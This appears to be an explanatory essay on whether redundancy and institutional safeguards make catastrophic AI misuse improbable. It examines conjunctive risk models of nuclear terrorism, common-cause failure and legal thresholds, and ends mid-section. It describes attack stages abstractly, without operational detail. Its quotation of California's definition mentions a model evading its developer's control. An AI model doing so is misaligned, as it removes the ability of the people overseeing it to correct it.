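# Do societal resilience and institutional checks make catastrophic AI misuse improbable?

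## What the claim says and what it assumes

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause very large harm. It differs from an accident, in which nobody intends harm, and from loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's direction. Governments and AI companies worry mainly about attacks on computer systems and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The worry grew in 2025. Several companies released models with extra protections that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts.

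Killing a large number of people is hard because an attacker has to get several different things right, and most of these steps have obstacles, such as a supplier who asks questions, a locked store, an inspector, or a friend who notices a change. A chatbot that answers chemistry questions removes none of these obstacles. Some people conclude that a person or small group using AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that public debate has exaggerated the danger.

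### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that catastrophic AI misuse is already improbable. People who hold this view point to the complexity of mass-casualty attacks and to the redundancy and institutional checks that societies have today. Redundancy means having several safeguards against the same harm, so that one can fail without the harm occurring. An institutional check is a safeguard run by an organisation, such as a police force, customs service, laboratory, supplier or AI company.

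The conditional form of the claim is that societal resilience and institutional checks would make catastrophic AI misuse improbable if society invested in them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, defend this form in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet.

Evidence against one form of the claim may not weaken the other. Showing that a determined group could slip past today's safeguards would weaken the strong form, but a defender of the conditional form can reply that this is why the investment is needed. To refute the conditional form, a critic would have to show that no realistic investment would be enough, or that its effects would come too late. The conditional form is also less reassuring than it seems, because it can be true even if the investment is never made and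 a catastrophe follows.

The strong form of the claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts hold that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain significant challenges for novices who want to make a weapon. Showing that catastrophic misuse is improbable takes a further argument, because a task can be a significant challenge for most people while a few manage it every year.

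### How large a catastrophe

Whether catastrophic AI misuse is improbable depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and writers on AI use the word for harms of very different sizes. In Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a personal essay by a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, catastrophic misuse means harm on a national or global scale that would radically worsen the course of events. An attack that killed 60 people would fall far short of that, but it could qualify as a catastrophe under Californian law. Two people could therefore disagree about whether "catastrophic misuse" is likely while agreeing on how likely each particular event is.

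Three thresholds separate the events: more than 50 deaths, more than 1,000 and more than 100,000. The lowest comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, by the law firm Goodwin (2025), describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

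The definition is narrower in some respects, and wider in others, than the bare number suggests. In the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also take one of three forms:

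- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Only expert-level help with a weapon is clearly misuse by people. An AI evading control is a different problem, and a person may or may not be behind crimes committed without human oversight.

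A threshold that counts only deaths is stricter than the statute. An attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 200 would meet California's threshold but fall short of 50 deaths. A cyberattack that ruined several companies could meet California's threshold without killing anyone. The statute also excludes harm from information that a model gives out if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. This exclusion ties the legal definition of catastrophe to what AI adds.

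The number 50 is arbitrary. A committee analysis from the California Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill set the line at more than 100 people. The figures of 1,000 and 100,000 do not come from SB 53. They are round numbers that separate a disaster on the scale of a neighbourhood from one on the scale of a city or a country.

Whether the claim holds can depend on how many deaths count as catastrophic, for several reasons. The most obvious is that a higher threshold demands more of the attacker. A group may need only one successful attack in a crowded place to kill more than 50 people. To kill more than 100,000, it needs either production and delivery on a scale that small groups have never managed or a harm that spreads by itself, as an epidemic does.

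There is also less evidence about larger attacks. Small groups have carried out enough attacks that killed more than 50 people to reason from, very few that killed more than 1,000, and none that killed more than 100,000. Defenders of the claim can treat the absence of attacks on the largest scale as proof that they are difficult. Critics can answer that several decades without one only loosely limit how likely such an attack is, especially if the tools available to attackers have changed since.

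Some safeguards, however, are most useful against the largest harms, because those harms can take longer to unfold. An explosion is over before an ambulance arrives, so the emergency services can do little to keep its toll under 50. An epidemic takes weeks or months to kill 100,000 people, and in that time governments can isolate the sick, distribute medicines and close schools.

Finally, the more people an attack would kill, the less likely it must be to count as "improbable". A 1% chance per decade of an attack that kills 100,000 people has the same expected death toll as a certain attack each decade that kills 1,000. A government that accepts a 1% chance of the smaller attack might reasonably reject the same chance of the larger one.

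### What safeguards do

A safeguard is anything that may stop an attacker at some step, such as a rule, a lock, an inspection or a person. Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for measures intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as filters that block dangerous questions. The claim requires the wider sense because most of the safeguards it relies on have nothing to do with AI and existed long before it.

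Some safeguards prevent misuse, some detect it, and others limit the damage. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, check who its customers are, and refuse dangerous requests. An informant may alert the police to a plot, or a disease-surveillance network may pick up an unusual outbreak. Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics limit the damage once people are ill.

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it, and its value depends on when it comes. Detecting a plot a month before the attack can prevent it entirely, whereas detecting an outbreak a week after the release can only limit the number of victims. Prevention and early detection therefore lower the chance that an attack happens, while late detection and damage limitation lower the chance that one that happens exceeds a given number of victims. A country might be poor at stopping attacks with 60 victims but rather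 good at keeping any attack below 100,000.

Resilience is the broadest of the terms. Bengio and colleagues define it as a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harmful shocks. Resisting comes before the shock and includes screening DNA orders. Absorbing means keeping vital functions going during the shock, for instance through quarantine. Recovery restores normal life, and adaptation makes society less vulnerable to the next shock. However, the glossary in their report omits "resist". This matters here because if resilience begins only once a shock has hit, a resilient society could suffer as many attacks as a fragile one and only cope with them better. Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience requires reducing both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

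Engineers call redundancy arranged in successive layers "defence in depth". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as a strategy of "multiple layers of independent safeguards", so that if one measure fails, others remain. Independence matters because safeguards offer far less protection if they can all fail for the same reason, and a list of a society's safeguards does not show whether they can. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures are against AI-related harm. This does not prove that the measures fail, and some have long histories in public health and disaster relief. But the lack of evidence should lower confidence that existing safeguards are enough, or that a particular investment would make them so.

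### One attempt and one decade

The word "improbable" creates a second ambiguity. It can describe the chance that a given attempt succeeds, which is what matters to a would-be attacker, or the chance that at least one attempt succeeds over some period, which a government has to care about.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts in a decade. If the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is 100, each attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the decade is about 9.5%. Even if *p* is small, judging whether a catastrophe is improbable also requires an estimate of *n*.

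AI could change both numbers. If it doubled the chance of success to two in a thousand and led twice as many groups to try, the chance of at least one success in the decade would rise from about 9.5% to about 33%. Real attempts also affect one another. A notorious attack may inspire imitators, but it may also lead the authorities to close the gap the attackers used.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI risk have no sound foundation, since there is neither a useful class of similar past events nor a precise model to derive them from. The objection has force, but it applies to both sides of the dispute, because calling catastrophic misuse improbable is a judgement of probability even without a figure. The conditional form of the claim is less vulnerable to this objection than the strong form. Its defenders can say that investment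 would lower the risk, whatever the risk is now, but that argument doesn't allow them to call catastrophic misuse improbable.

### The six steps of an attack

To carry out a mass-casualty attack with a weapon it must make itself, a small group has to do six things. It must have the necessary skill, obtain the materials, produce the weapon, test it well enough to trust it, deliver it to its intended victims, and stay undetected throughout.

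Different safeguards apply at different steps. An AI company may refuse to help with the skill, a supplier may decline to sell the materials, and a guard may prevent delivery. Staying undetected differs from the other five steps because it lasts from the first suspicious question until the attack ends, so the group could be detected during any of them.

Barak gives a similar list of bottlenecks for CBRN attacks: getting materials, manufacturing and distribution, all without being detected. He contrasts these attacks, which are very rare, with cyberattacks, which individuals, criminal gangs and states carry out all the time. The claim is therefore stronger for CBRN attacks, because much of its support comes from physical obstacles, and an attacker who works entirely by computer faces fewer of them. But Barak adds that, among CBRN weapons, biological ones may depend most on information, because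 many potential attackers may be able to get the necessary materials and equipment.

### Six premises

The case for the claim, in either form, draws on six premises.

1. The steps multiply into a small chance. All of them must succeed, so moderate odds at each leave poor odds overall.
2. Safeguards fail independently. An attacker who gets past one is no likelier to get past the next.
3. Past attempts at mass killing mostly failed, or killed far fewer people than the attackers intended.
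4. Plots need other people, and other people talk or refuse.
5. AI helps with few of the steps, and leaves the rest as hard as before.
6. Society adapts in time, so that safeguards improve at least as fast as the means of attack.

The premises depend on one another to different degrees. Multiplying the odds at each step gives the right answer only if those odds account for what happened at earlier steps. Estimating each step separately and then multiplying requires the steps to be independent. The argument from past failures doesn't require this calculation. If attempts have mostly failed, that is a reason to expect future attempts to fail, whatever the cause. But attackers made nearly all of those attempts without capable AI, so the record remains a guide only as long as AI changes little.

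The premise that an attacker needs other people depends more than any other on who the attacker is. It applies strongly to a conspiracy of 20 but hardly at all to someone who works alone. An insider whose job already puts them past some of the safeguards may not need an accomplice either.

The claim then depends heavily on the fifth premise, which concerns uplift, meaning how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a step compared with the tools they already had. Experts disagree about uplift. Some stress the material barriers that remain, while Bengio and colleagues describe the opposing concern that AI systems can combine scattered information, tailor advice to a particular malicious purpose and so lower the barriers of expertise. If uplift is small, the strong form of the claim can hold even if other premises are considerably weakened, because the historical record still applies.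 If uplift is large at several steps, the record is a much less reliable guide and the odds at each step must be estimated again.

The conditional form depends more on the sixth premise, which concerns speed. Barak thinks AI models' refusals to answer CBRN questions "buy time", because steady advances in open-source models mean that companies will not always be able to block such information. On that view, refusals are useful while they last, but how useful depends on what governments and companies build in the meantime.

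## Multiplying the steps of an attack

The first of the six premises is a conjunctive argument, meaning an argument that an outcome is improbable because many things must all happen for it to occur. Writers on nuclear terrorism have developed this kind of argument furthest. Two scholars of the subject multiply the odds at successive steps. One concludes that an attempt has less than one chance in a million of succeeding, and the other that there is a 29% chance of an attack within a decade.

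Part of the argument holds without any multiplication, because the chance of completing every step cannot exceed the chance of completing the hardest one. If a group has a one in a thousand chance of obtaining the material for a weapon, its chance of carrying out the attack is at most one in a thousand, however good it is at everything else.

Multiplying the odds at each step gives a lower figure, but it requires knowing how the steps are related. Suppose an attack has six steps, and half of all groups would pass any given one. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If the same groups pass every step, the chance is 50%. If every group fails at least one step, it is zero.

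### Mueller's 20 hurdles

The political scientist John Mueller made the case in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (2010), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He goes through the steps of the route that most experts consider the most plausible for terrorists, building a nuclear device from stolen material. The group must corrupt insiders, any of whom could betray or cheat it. It must move the material a long way, probably with security forces in pursuit, and assemble a team of specialists without making their friends, families or the police suspicious. The team must then work in secret for months or longer, get the finished device into another country and hand it to equally skilled and committed collaborators.

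Mueller counts 20 obstacles. He grants that a group might overcome any one of them, but argues that this is little evidence that it could overcome them all. If the group has a 50% chance at each obstacle, its chance of success is 0.5^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Mueller considers 50% deliberately generous to the terrorists. At one in three, which he considers somewhat more realistic, the chance falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. Both figures are for a single attempt.

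Mueller adds that terrorists who thought the task through would reach the same conclusion and give up, so attempts would be rare as well as unlikely to succeed. As evidence he cites a memo, found on an al Qaeda laptop seized in Pakistan in 2004, that advised members to use what was available and not to despair over what was out of reach. In a later chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he observes that terrorists had kept to conventional methods in their many attacks since 2001.

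Mueller describes the 20 obstacles in detail but applies the same odds to all of them, without estimating how hard each one is. His result therefore depends heavily on how many obstacles he chose to count.

### Bunn's model

Bunn, then a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, also multiplies the odds of each step in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), but he starts from the number of groups that might try and allows them several ways of getting the material. His example assumes that each attempt follows one of four routes, with the following odds.

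| Route to the material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

An attempt therefore obtains the material 20% of the time. Bunn puts the chance of then producing a working weapon at 0.4, and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 0.7. The chance *s* that an attempt ends in an attack is

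*s* = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

He assumes that two groups in the world are capable enough to have some chance, and that each has a 0.3 probability of making a serious attempt in a given year. That makes *A* = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 attempts a year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*A* = 1 − 0.944^0.6 ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4%, and the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or about 29%. Two of the equations in the article contain misprints, but the values that Bunn lists give these results.

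Bunn writes that the factors behind his 29% figure are too uncertain for anyone to calculate the risk reliably. He calls his values "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of obtaining the material and the chance of making a weapon from it cuts the ten-year risk from 29% to 8%. Bunn knew of between three and six attempts to acquire material over the previous 15 years, which would imply that each group had a 10% to 20% chance of making an attempt in a given year. He chose 30% to allow for attempts that nobody detected. Using only the known attempts, his model gives a ten-year risk of between 11% and 21%.

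### Why the two answers differ

Mueller's figures are for one attempt, but Bunn's headline figure is for a decade, in which his model implies six attempts. Six attempts at Mueller's more generous odds would give a total chance of about 1 in 175,000, which is still some 50,000 times lower than Bunn's 29%.

Most of this gap comes from how many steps each of them divides the attack into. Bunn uses three: obtaining the material, making the weapon and delivering it. A one-in-two chance at each of three steps would give 12.5% overall, and a one-in-three chance would give 3.7%. Bunn's 5.6% lies between the two, so he gives the terrorists about the same chance at each step as Mueller does. But Mueller applies those odds to 20 smaller steps. For 20 steps to yield 5.6%, a group would need a chance of about 87% at each.

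Splitting a step into smaller parts should not change the chance of completing it. If a group has a 50% chance of completing a step, and an analyst splits it into two equally difficult parts, the group must have about a 71% chance of completing each part. An analyst who gives each part 50% instead has halved the group's chance of completing the step without learning anything new about the attack. Mueller may still be right that some of his obstacles are very hard to overcome, but he would need evidence about those obstacles to show it.

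In Bunn's calculation, having several routes does not in itself raise the chance of success, because each attempt follows only one. The 20% chance of getting the material is an average over the four routes, so adding another of average difficulty would leave it unchanged. Extra routes help a group much more if it can try another after one fails. With Bunn's odds, a group that tried all four would get the material about 57% of the time, assuming that failure on one route does not affect the next. That assumption is too favourable to the attacker, since a failed theft may alert the police. Mueller also considers other routes, such as a gift from a friendly state or the theft of a finished weapon, and judges them even less promising than the one he analyses.

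Repeated attempts can't explain the gap either, because six attempts multiply a small chance by at most six. Repetition matters more when a single attempt has a moderate chance of success. A group with a 50% chance of completing each of an attack's six steps fails more than 98% of the time, yet ten independent attempts have about a 15% chance of at least one success, and 44 have about a 50% chance.

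The remaining difference is whether the odds at each step are conditional on success at the earlier ones. Several of Mueller's obstacles are tests of whether the people involved stay loyal and keep quiet. A conspiracy that has kept its secret through a theft and a border crossing should therefore have better odds at the next such obstacle than a group chosen at random. Bunn's estimate of the chance of making a weapon, by contrast, is explicitly for a group that already has the material.

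### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a "multiple-stage fallacy" in which someone divides the path to an outcome into stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. He argues that this method can make almost anything look improbable because people forget to ask how likely each stage is once the earlier ones have succeeded, hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and overlook ways of reaching the outcome that bypass some stages.

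His main example comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination in 2016. Silver had kept the odds at about 50% throughout, although surviving the first stages would itself be evidence that Trump could survive the later ones. Trump's win alone does not prove that the 2% figure was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

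Defenders of multiplication can reply that these errors lie in the inputs. If each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps and every route is counted, the calculation is correct, and a small result means the outcome is improbable. They can also point to the opposite error. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described evidence that people tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will occur, which is one reason plans often run late. Someone who imagines a terrorist plot as a continuous story may find it more believable than its many points of failure justify.

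The same psychologists reported that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several possible events will occur. A reader of Mueller's list could overestimate the chance that a single plot succeeds and still underestimate the chance that at least one of many plots succeeds over a decade.

Analysts can partly check an estimate by calculating the risk at more than one level of detail. If three broad stages give 5% and 20 narrow ones give one in a million, at least one set of figures is wrong, and they have to find out which before relying on either.

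### Attackers of different ability

Conditional odds matter most when attackers differ widely in ability. Suppose that 1% of attackers have a 90% chance of passing each of six steps, the other 99% have a 10% chance, and the steps are independent for any one attacker. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of passing a step is 10.8%, and raising that average to the sixth power gives about 1 in 630,000.

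The true chance for an attacker picked at random is

0.01 × 0.9^6 + 0.99 × 0.1^6 ≈ 0.0053,

or about 1 in 188. Multiplying the averages understates it by a factor of more than 3,000. The reason is that each step removes most of the incompetent attackers and few of the competent ones, so the people who reach the later steps are far from average.

| Step | Competent share of those who reach it | Chance that they pass it |
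|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% |
| 4 | 88% | 80% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 89% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% |

Each figure in the last column is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them gives the right answer, apart from rounding. An analyst who studied only the first step, where nearly nine in ten fail, would badly misjudge the sixth step.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how ability is distributed among people who want to kill on a large scale. But the example shows why the failures of ordinary attackers reveal little about the most capable ones, who account for nearly all the successes in it. The danger also depends on how AI helps attackers. If AI doubled every incompetent attacker's odds at each step from 10% to 20%, the overall chance of success would rise by only about 1%, because someone with a 20% chance at each of six steps would still almost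 always fail. If AI instead made one more attacker in a hundred as good as the competent ones, the overall chance would double. Experiments that measure the average improvement among novices could miss this second effect if only a few of them became competent.

### Defences as a system

Estimating the steps one by one also leaves out a safeguard's effect on the rest of a plot. In 2006 US government investigators tested the border with Canada by trying to carry weapons-grade uranium across it, and they succeeded in three out of four attempts. Michael Levi, a physicist who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*, argued in an interview for Government Executive's *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2008) that a border crossing is only one part of a plot. He said a group must also acquire the material, build the weapon, move it and detonate it, so the test did not mean that the country had a one-in-four chance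 of stopping a nuclear attack.

So far this repeats the conjunctive argument, but Levi also considers how a barrier changes a plot that it fails to stop. A group that expects a difficult obstacle may recruit more people, and each recruit could inform the police. The barrier then makes the plot more likely to fail at a different step, which a test of the barrier alone would not detect. Levi therefore wants officials to judge defences as one system, by the chance that a whole plot gets through.

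On this view, the steps are dependent in a way that favours the defender, because passing one may use up money, time or secrecy that the group needs for the next. Simply multiplying the steps' probabilities can therefore overestimate the attack's chance of success, whereas differences in ability between groups make the product too low. Safeguards may not fail independently either, since a shared cause can disable several at once.

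Attackers also adapt to defences. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) makes this a central criticism of event-tree analysis, the method Mueller and Bunn use, which multiplies the probabilities along a chain of events. Engineers use it to assess the reliability of nuclear reactors, whose parts have fairly stable failure rates, but terrorists learn and change their plans. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and the number of civilians killed stayed similar.

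Downes and Hobbs add that an analyst using an event tree has to assume things the model should calculate. Bunn has to set in advance how often a group will choose the black market, although that choice depends on how the group rates its chances on every route. In one of his examples, he assumes that better security halves the success rate of thefts, cuts that of black-market purchases by 40%, and discourages groups enough to reduce their attempts by 20%. The ten-year risk then falls from 29% to 14%. Without the assumed discouragement, it would fall only to about 17%, and it would fall even less if groups responded by recruiting more people and planning better, as Bunn acknowledges they might.

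They conclude more broadly that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", with too little evidence to support any number. They note that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. They overstate the disagreement somewhat by treating both figures as annual. The lower is Mueller's odds for a single attempt, and the higher is a forecast for a decade. If Mueller's lower odds applied to six attempts in a decade, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 300 million, which is still far too wide for an average of the estimates to be meaningful.

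Agreement between estimates can mislead as well. Bunn's 29% equals the average answer in Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts on the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years, but Bunn attributes the match to coincidence. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) lists a 2005 paper by Edieal Pinker among works critical of the survey. Yet Pinker also maintains that weighing the costs and benefits of a defence is meaningless without some estimate of how likely an attack is. Governments have to decide how much to spend on defences whether or not they estimate the risk.

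Downes and Hobbs would use the models only to show where experts disagree and what evidence might settle the matter. Comparing Mueller with Bunn this way is useful because it directs attention to whether the chance of getting past a typical obstacle is closer to 50% or 87%, and to how many capable groups exist.

### Allison's bets

If the models cannot establish how likely an attack is, comparing past forecasts with events may at least rule out some answers. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged it more likely than not that, without significant new preventive action, terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb within the next decade. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and he lost.

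In *Nuclear Terrorism*, which reviews his earlier forecast, Allison (2018) did not conclude that he had been wrong. He compared the decade to one toss of a coin weighted 51 to 49 in favour of heads. A single tail is weak evidence against such a coin, and he thought refuting his estimate statistically would take a lifetime of decades without an attack. He then put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, and again none occurred.

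Allison is right that one quiet decade proves little, but it is some evidence against his estimate. A decade without an attack had a 49% chance if his 51% was correct and a 99% chance if the true figure was 1%. The first quiet decade was therefore about twice as likely under the lower estimate, and two in a row were about four times as likely. Mueller's Cato Institute chapter cites an older forecast, from 1995, in which Allison expected nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of that decade unless governments took determined action.

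That condition makes the forecasts hard to judge, because governments did act. Allison points to the removal of weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and to more than 50 civilian research reactors that operators shut down or converted to safer fuel. The campaign against al Qaeda also killed or captured most of its leaders. By itself, the absence of attacks could mean either that the danger was always small or that prevention worked.

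The record is even less help in choosing between Mueller and Bunn. If the chance of an attack had been 29% per decade, the chance of none in the 20 years since Bunn's article would have been about 50%, compared with almost 100% on Mueller's figures. The absence of an attack therefore favours Mueller by only two to one. It is much stronger evidence against claims of very high annual risk. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, calculated that a 20% annual chance, a figure then under discussion, would compound to nearly 90% over ten years. Its author thought the true risk was about ten times lower. At 2% a year, the chance of no attack in 20 years is about two in three.

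### How small gains compound

The conjunctive argument can show how the risk would change even if its absolute numbers are doubtful. Suppose that an attacker has a 50% chance at each of six independent steps, and that AI raises each chance to 70%. The chance of success rises from 1.6% to 11.8%, a factor of about 7.5 (1.4^6). If AI raises only two of the steps, the chance roughly doubles, to 3.1%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 15% without AI to 27% if AI helps with two steps, and to 71% if it helps with all six.

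This effect grows with the number of steps. With 20 steps, raising the odds of success at each from 50% to 70% would increase the overall chance more than 800-fold, from about one in a million to about 1 in 1,250. The same increase at only two of the steps would not quite double the chance. A long chain is therefore reassuring only if nothing improves the attacker's odds across most of the steps. How much AI raises the odds, and at how many steps, has to be measured.

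One very difficult step limits how much help with the other steps can improve an attacker's chances. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success and a sixth has a one in a thousand chance, the attacker's overall chance is 1 in 32,000. Raising the five easier steps to 70% improves it to about 1 in 6,000, and making them certain would improve it only to 1 in 1,000. Nuclear terrorism probably has a step like this. Mueller points out that terrorists cannot produce the material for a bomb themselves because that takes an industrial effort, and the Arms Control Wonk post gives the difficulty of acquiring the material as the reason for its lower estimate.

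This makes nuclear weapons an unusually favourable case for the conjunctive argument. Other attacks may have no single step that is as hard. For a biological weapon, the most obvious candidate is getting what is needed to make one, but Barak suggests that many potential attackers could do this. If that is correct, the argument depends on several moderately hard steps, and AI might change attackers' odds of completing them.

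The conjunctive argument does show that a single attempt at a complex attack usually fails. Even with Bunn's figures, which are high enough to alarm most governments, more than 94% of attempts fail. These odds give would-be attackers good reason not to try, and the resulting drop in attempts is a real benefit. But the risk a government faces over ten years could still be negligible or serious, depending on how many groups try, how capable the best of them are, and whether their odds are improving.

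## When safeguards fail together

If safeguards fail independently, their failure rates can be multiplied, just like the probabilities of the steps in an attack. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 1,000, and a fourth with the same failure rate would make it once in 10,000. This arithmetic underlies the second premise, that an attacker who gets past one safeguard is no likelier to get past the next. It also makes adding one more safeguard look like an easy way to become much safer.

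### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known image of layered protection is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each barrier between a hazard and its possible victims is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the barrier's weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on medical errors, describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with a hazard reaching the patient only when all of them line up by chance.

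An analyst who multiplies the failure rates of the slices assumes that a hole in one slice does not make a hole in the next more likely. Reason's wider account gives grounds to doubt this. *It is time to talk about people*, an article on health care, describes his distinction between active failures and latent errors. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system, and latent errors are weaknesses in the system that contribute to those acts. A hospital that cuts its training budget creates a latent error that may open holes in several slices at once.

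The image of holes lining up by chance fits accidents better than attacks, because attackers can look for a place where the holes already line up. Bunn (2004) notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that intelligent attackers may think of a strategy that the designers missed. But attackers rarely know where the holes line up, and searching can expose them.

### The beta-factor model

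A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which engineers use to assess safety equipment. It divides each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the safeguards together, and the rest come from causes that affect one safeguard at a time. If each safeguard fails with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* of them fail is approximately

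β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*.

If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, the chance that all three fail is about 0.01 + 0.09^3 = 0.0107, or 1 in 93. If the failures were independent, it would be 1 in 1,000. Adding more safeguards exposed to the same cause would barely lower this chance, because that cause alone defeats them all 1 time in 100.

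| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

The chance that all safeguards fail cannot fall below β*q*, here 1 in 100, however many a society adds. With the same figures, the first safeguard stops 90% of attackers. The second stops 82% of those who got past the first, and the third stops only 41% of those who got past both, because most attackers who reach the third safeguard do so through a common cause that has disabled all three.

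The model can also help decide where to spend money. With three safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 93. Adding a fourth lowers it to 1 in 99, halving the share of failures with a common cause lowers it to about 1 in 171, and halving every safeguard's failure rate lowers it to about 1 in 196. Even if only one failure in 100 had a shared cause (β = 0.01), the chance of all three failing would be about 1 in 500, twice what it would be if failures were independent.

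Defenders of the claim can rightly answer that 1 in 93 is still nine times better than 1 in 10, so safeguards are useful even in this model. But nobody knows β for the safeguards that matter here. Engineers can estimate it for the pumps and valves of nuclear power plants from long operating records, but safeguards against mass-casualty attacks face real attackers too rarely to produce such records. A β estimated from accidents would probably be too low for attacks, because attackers can choose which shared weakness to exploit. The model is also crude, since it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, when a real one might disable only two out of three.

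### Two accidents with a shared cause

In the nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on March 11, 2011, safeguards failed together from a shared physical cause. *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) reports that the earthquake and tsunami left the plant without alternating or direct current and cut it off from its heat sink, where a plant discharges its reactors' heat. The same water hit systems that were supposed to back one another up. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* reproduces the International Atomic Energy Agency's lesson that layers of defence need to be independent and diverse enough that one hazard does not challenge them all at once.

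The shared cause of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a mismatch between two numbers. CrowdStrike sells software that detects attacks on computers, and it regularly sends its customers small files describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one type of file. The definition for that type listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The company says the mismatch "evaded multiple layers of build validation and testing".

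Each layer missed the error for a related reason. The tests always used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so the software never had to read the missing value. A stress test and the first several files the company sent to customers passed because they used the wildcard too. A separate validator checked every new file before release, but its designers had also built it to expect 21 inputs. On July 19 the company sent out a file that required a real comparison with the 21st value, and computers crashed when they tried to read it.

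Another check based on the same definition would also have passed the file. A different kind of safeguard, which CrowdStrike has since introduced, might have limited the damage. The company now sends each new file to a few machines first and releases it more widely only if they keep working. The episode also shows that a good track record can mislead, since several releases had succeeded without revealing the fault because none of them had triggered it.

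Both cases were accidents, and nobody was looking for the shared weakness in either. They show that a common cause of failure can go unnoticed even in systems that competent engineers designed with several layers. We cannot infer from them how often safeguards against a deliberate attack share a weakness.

### When more security produces less

An extra safeguard adds less protection if the same cause can defeat both it and the existing ones. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that an extra safeguard can even make a system less secure. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he described three ways in which extra guards could backfire.

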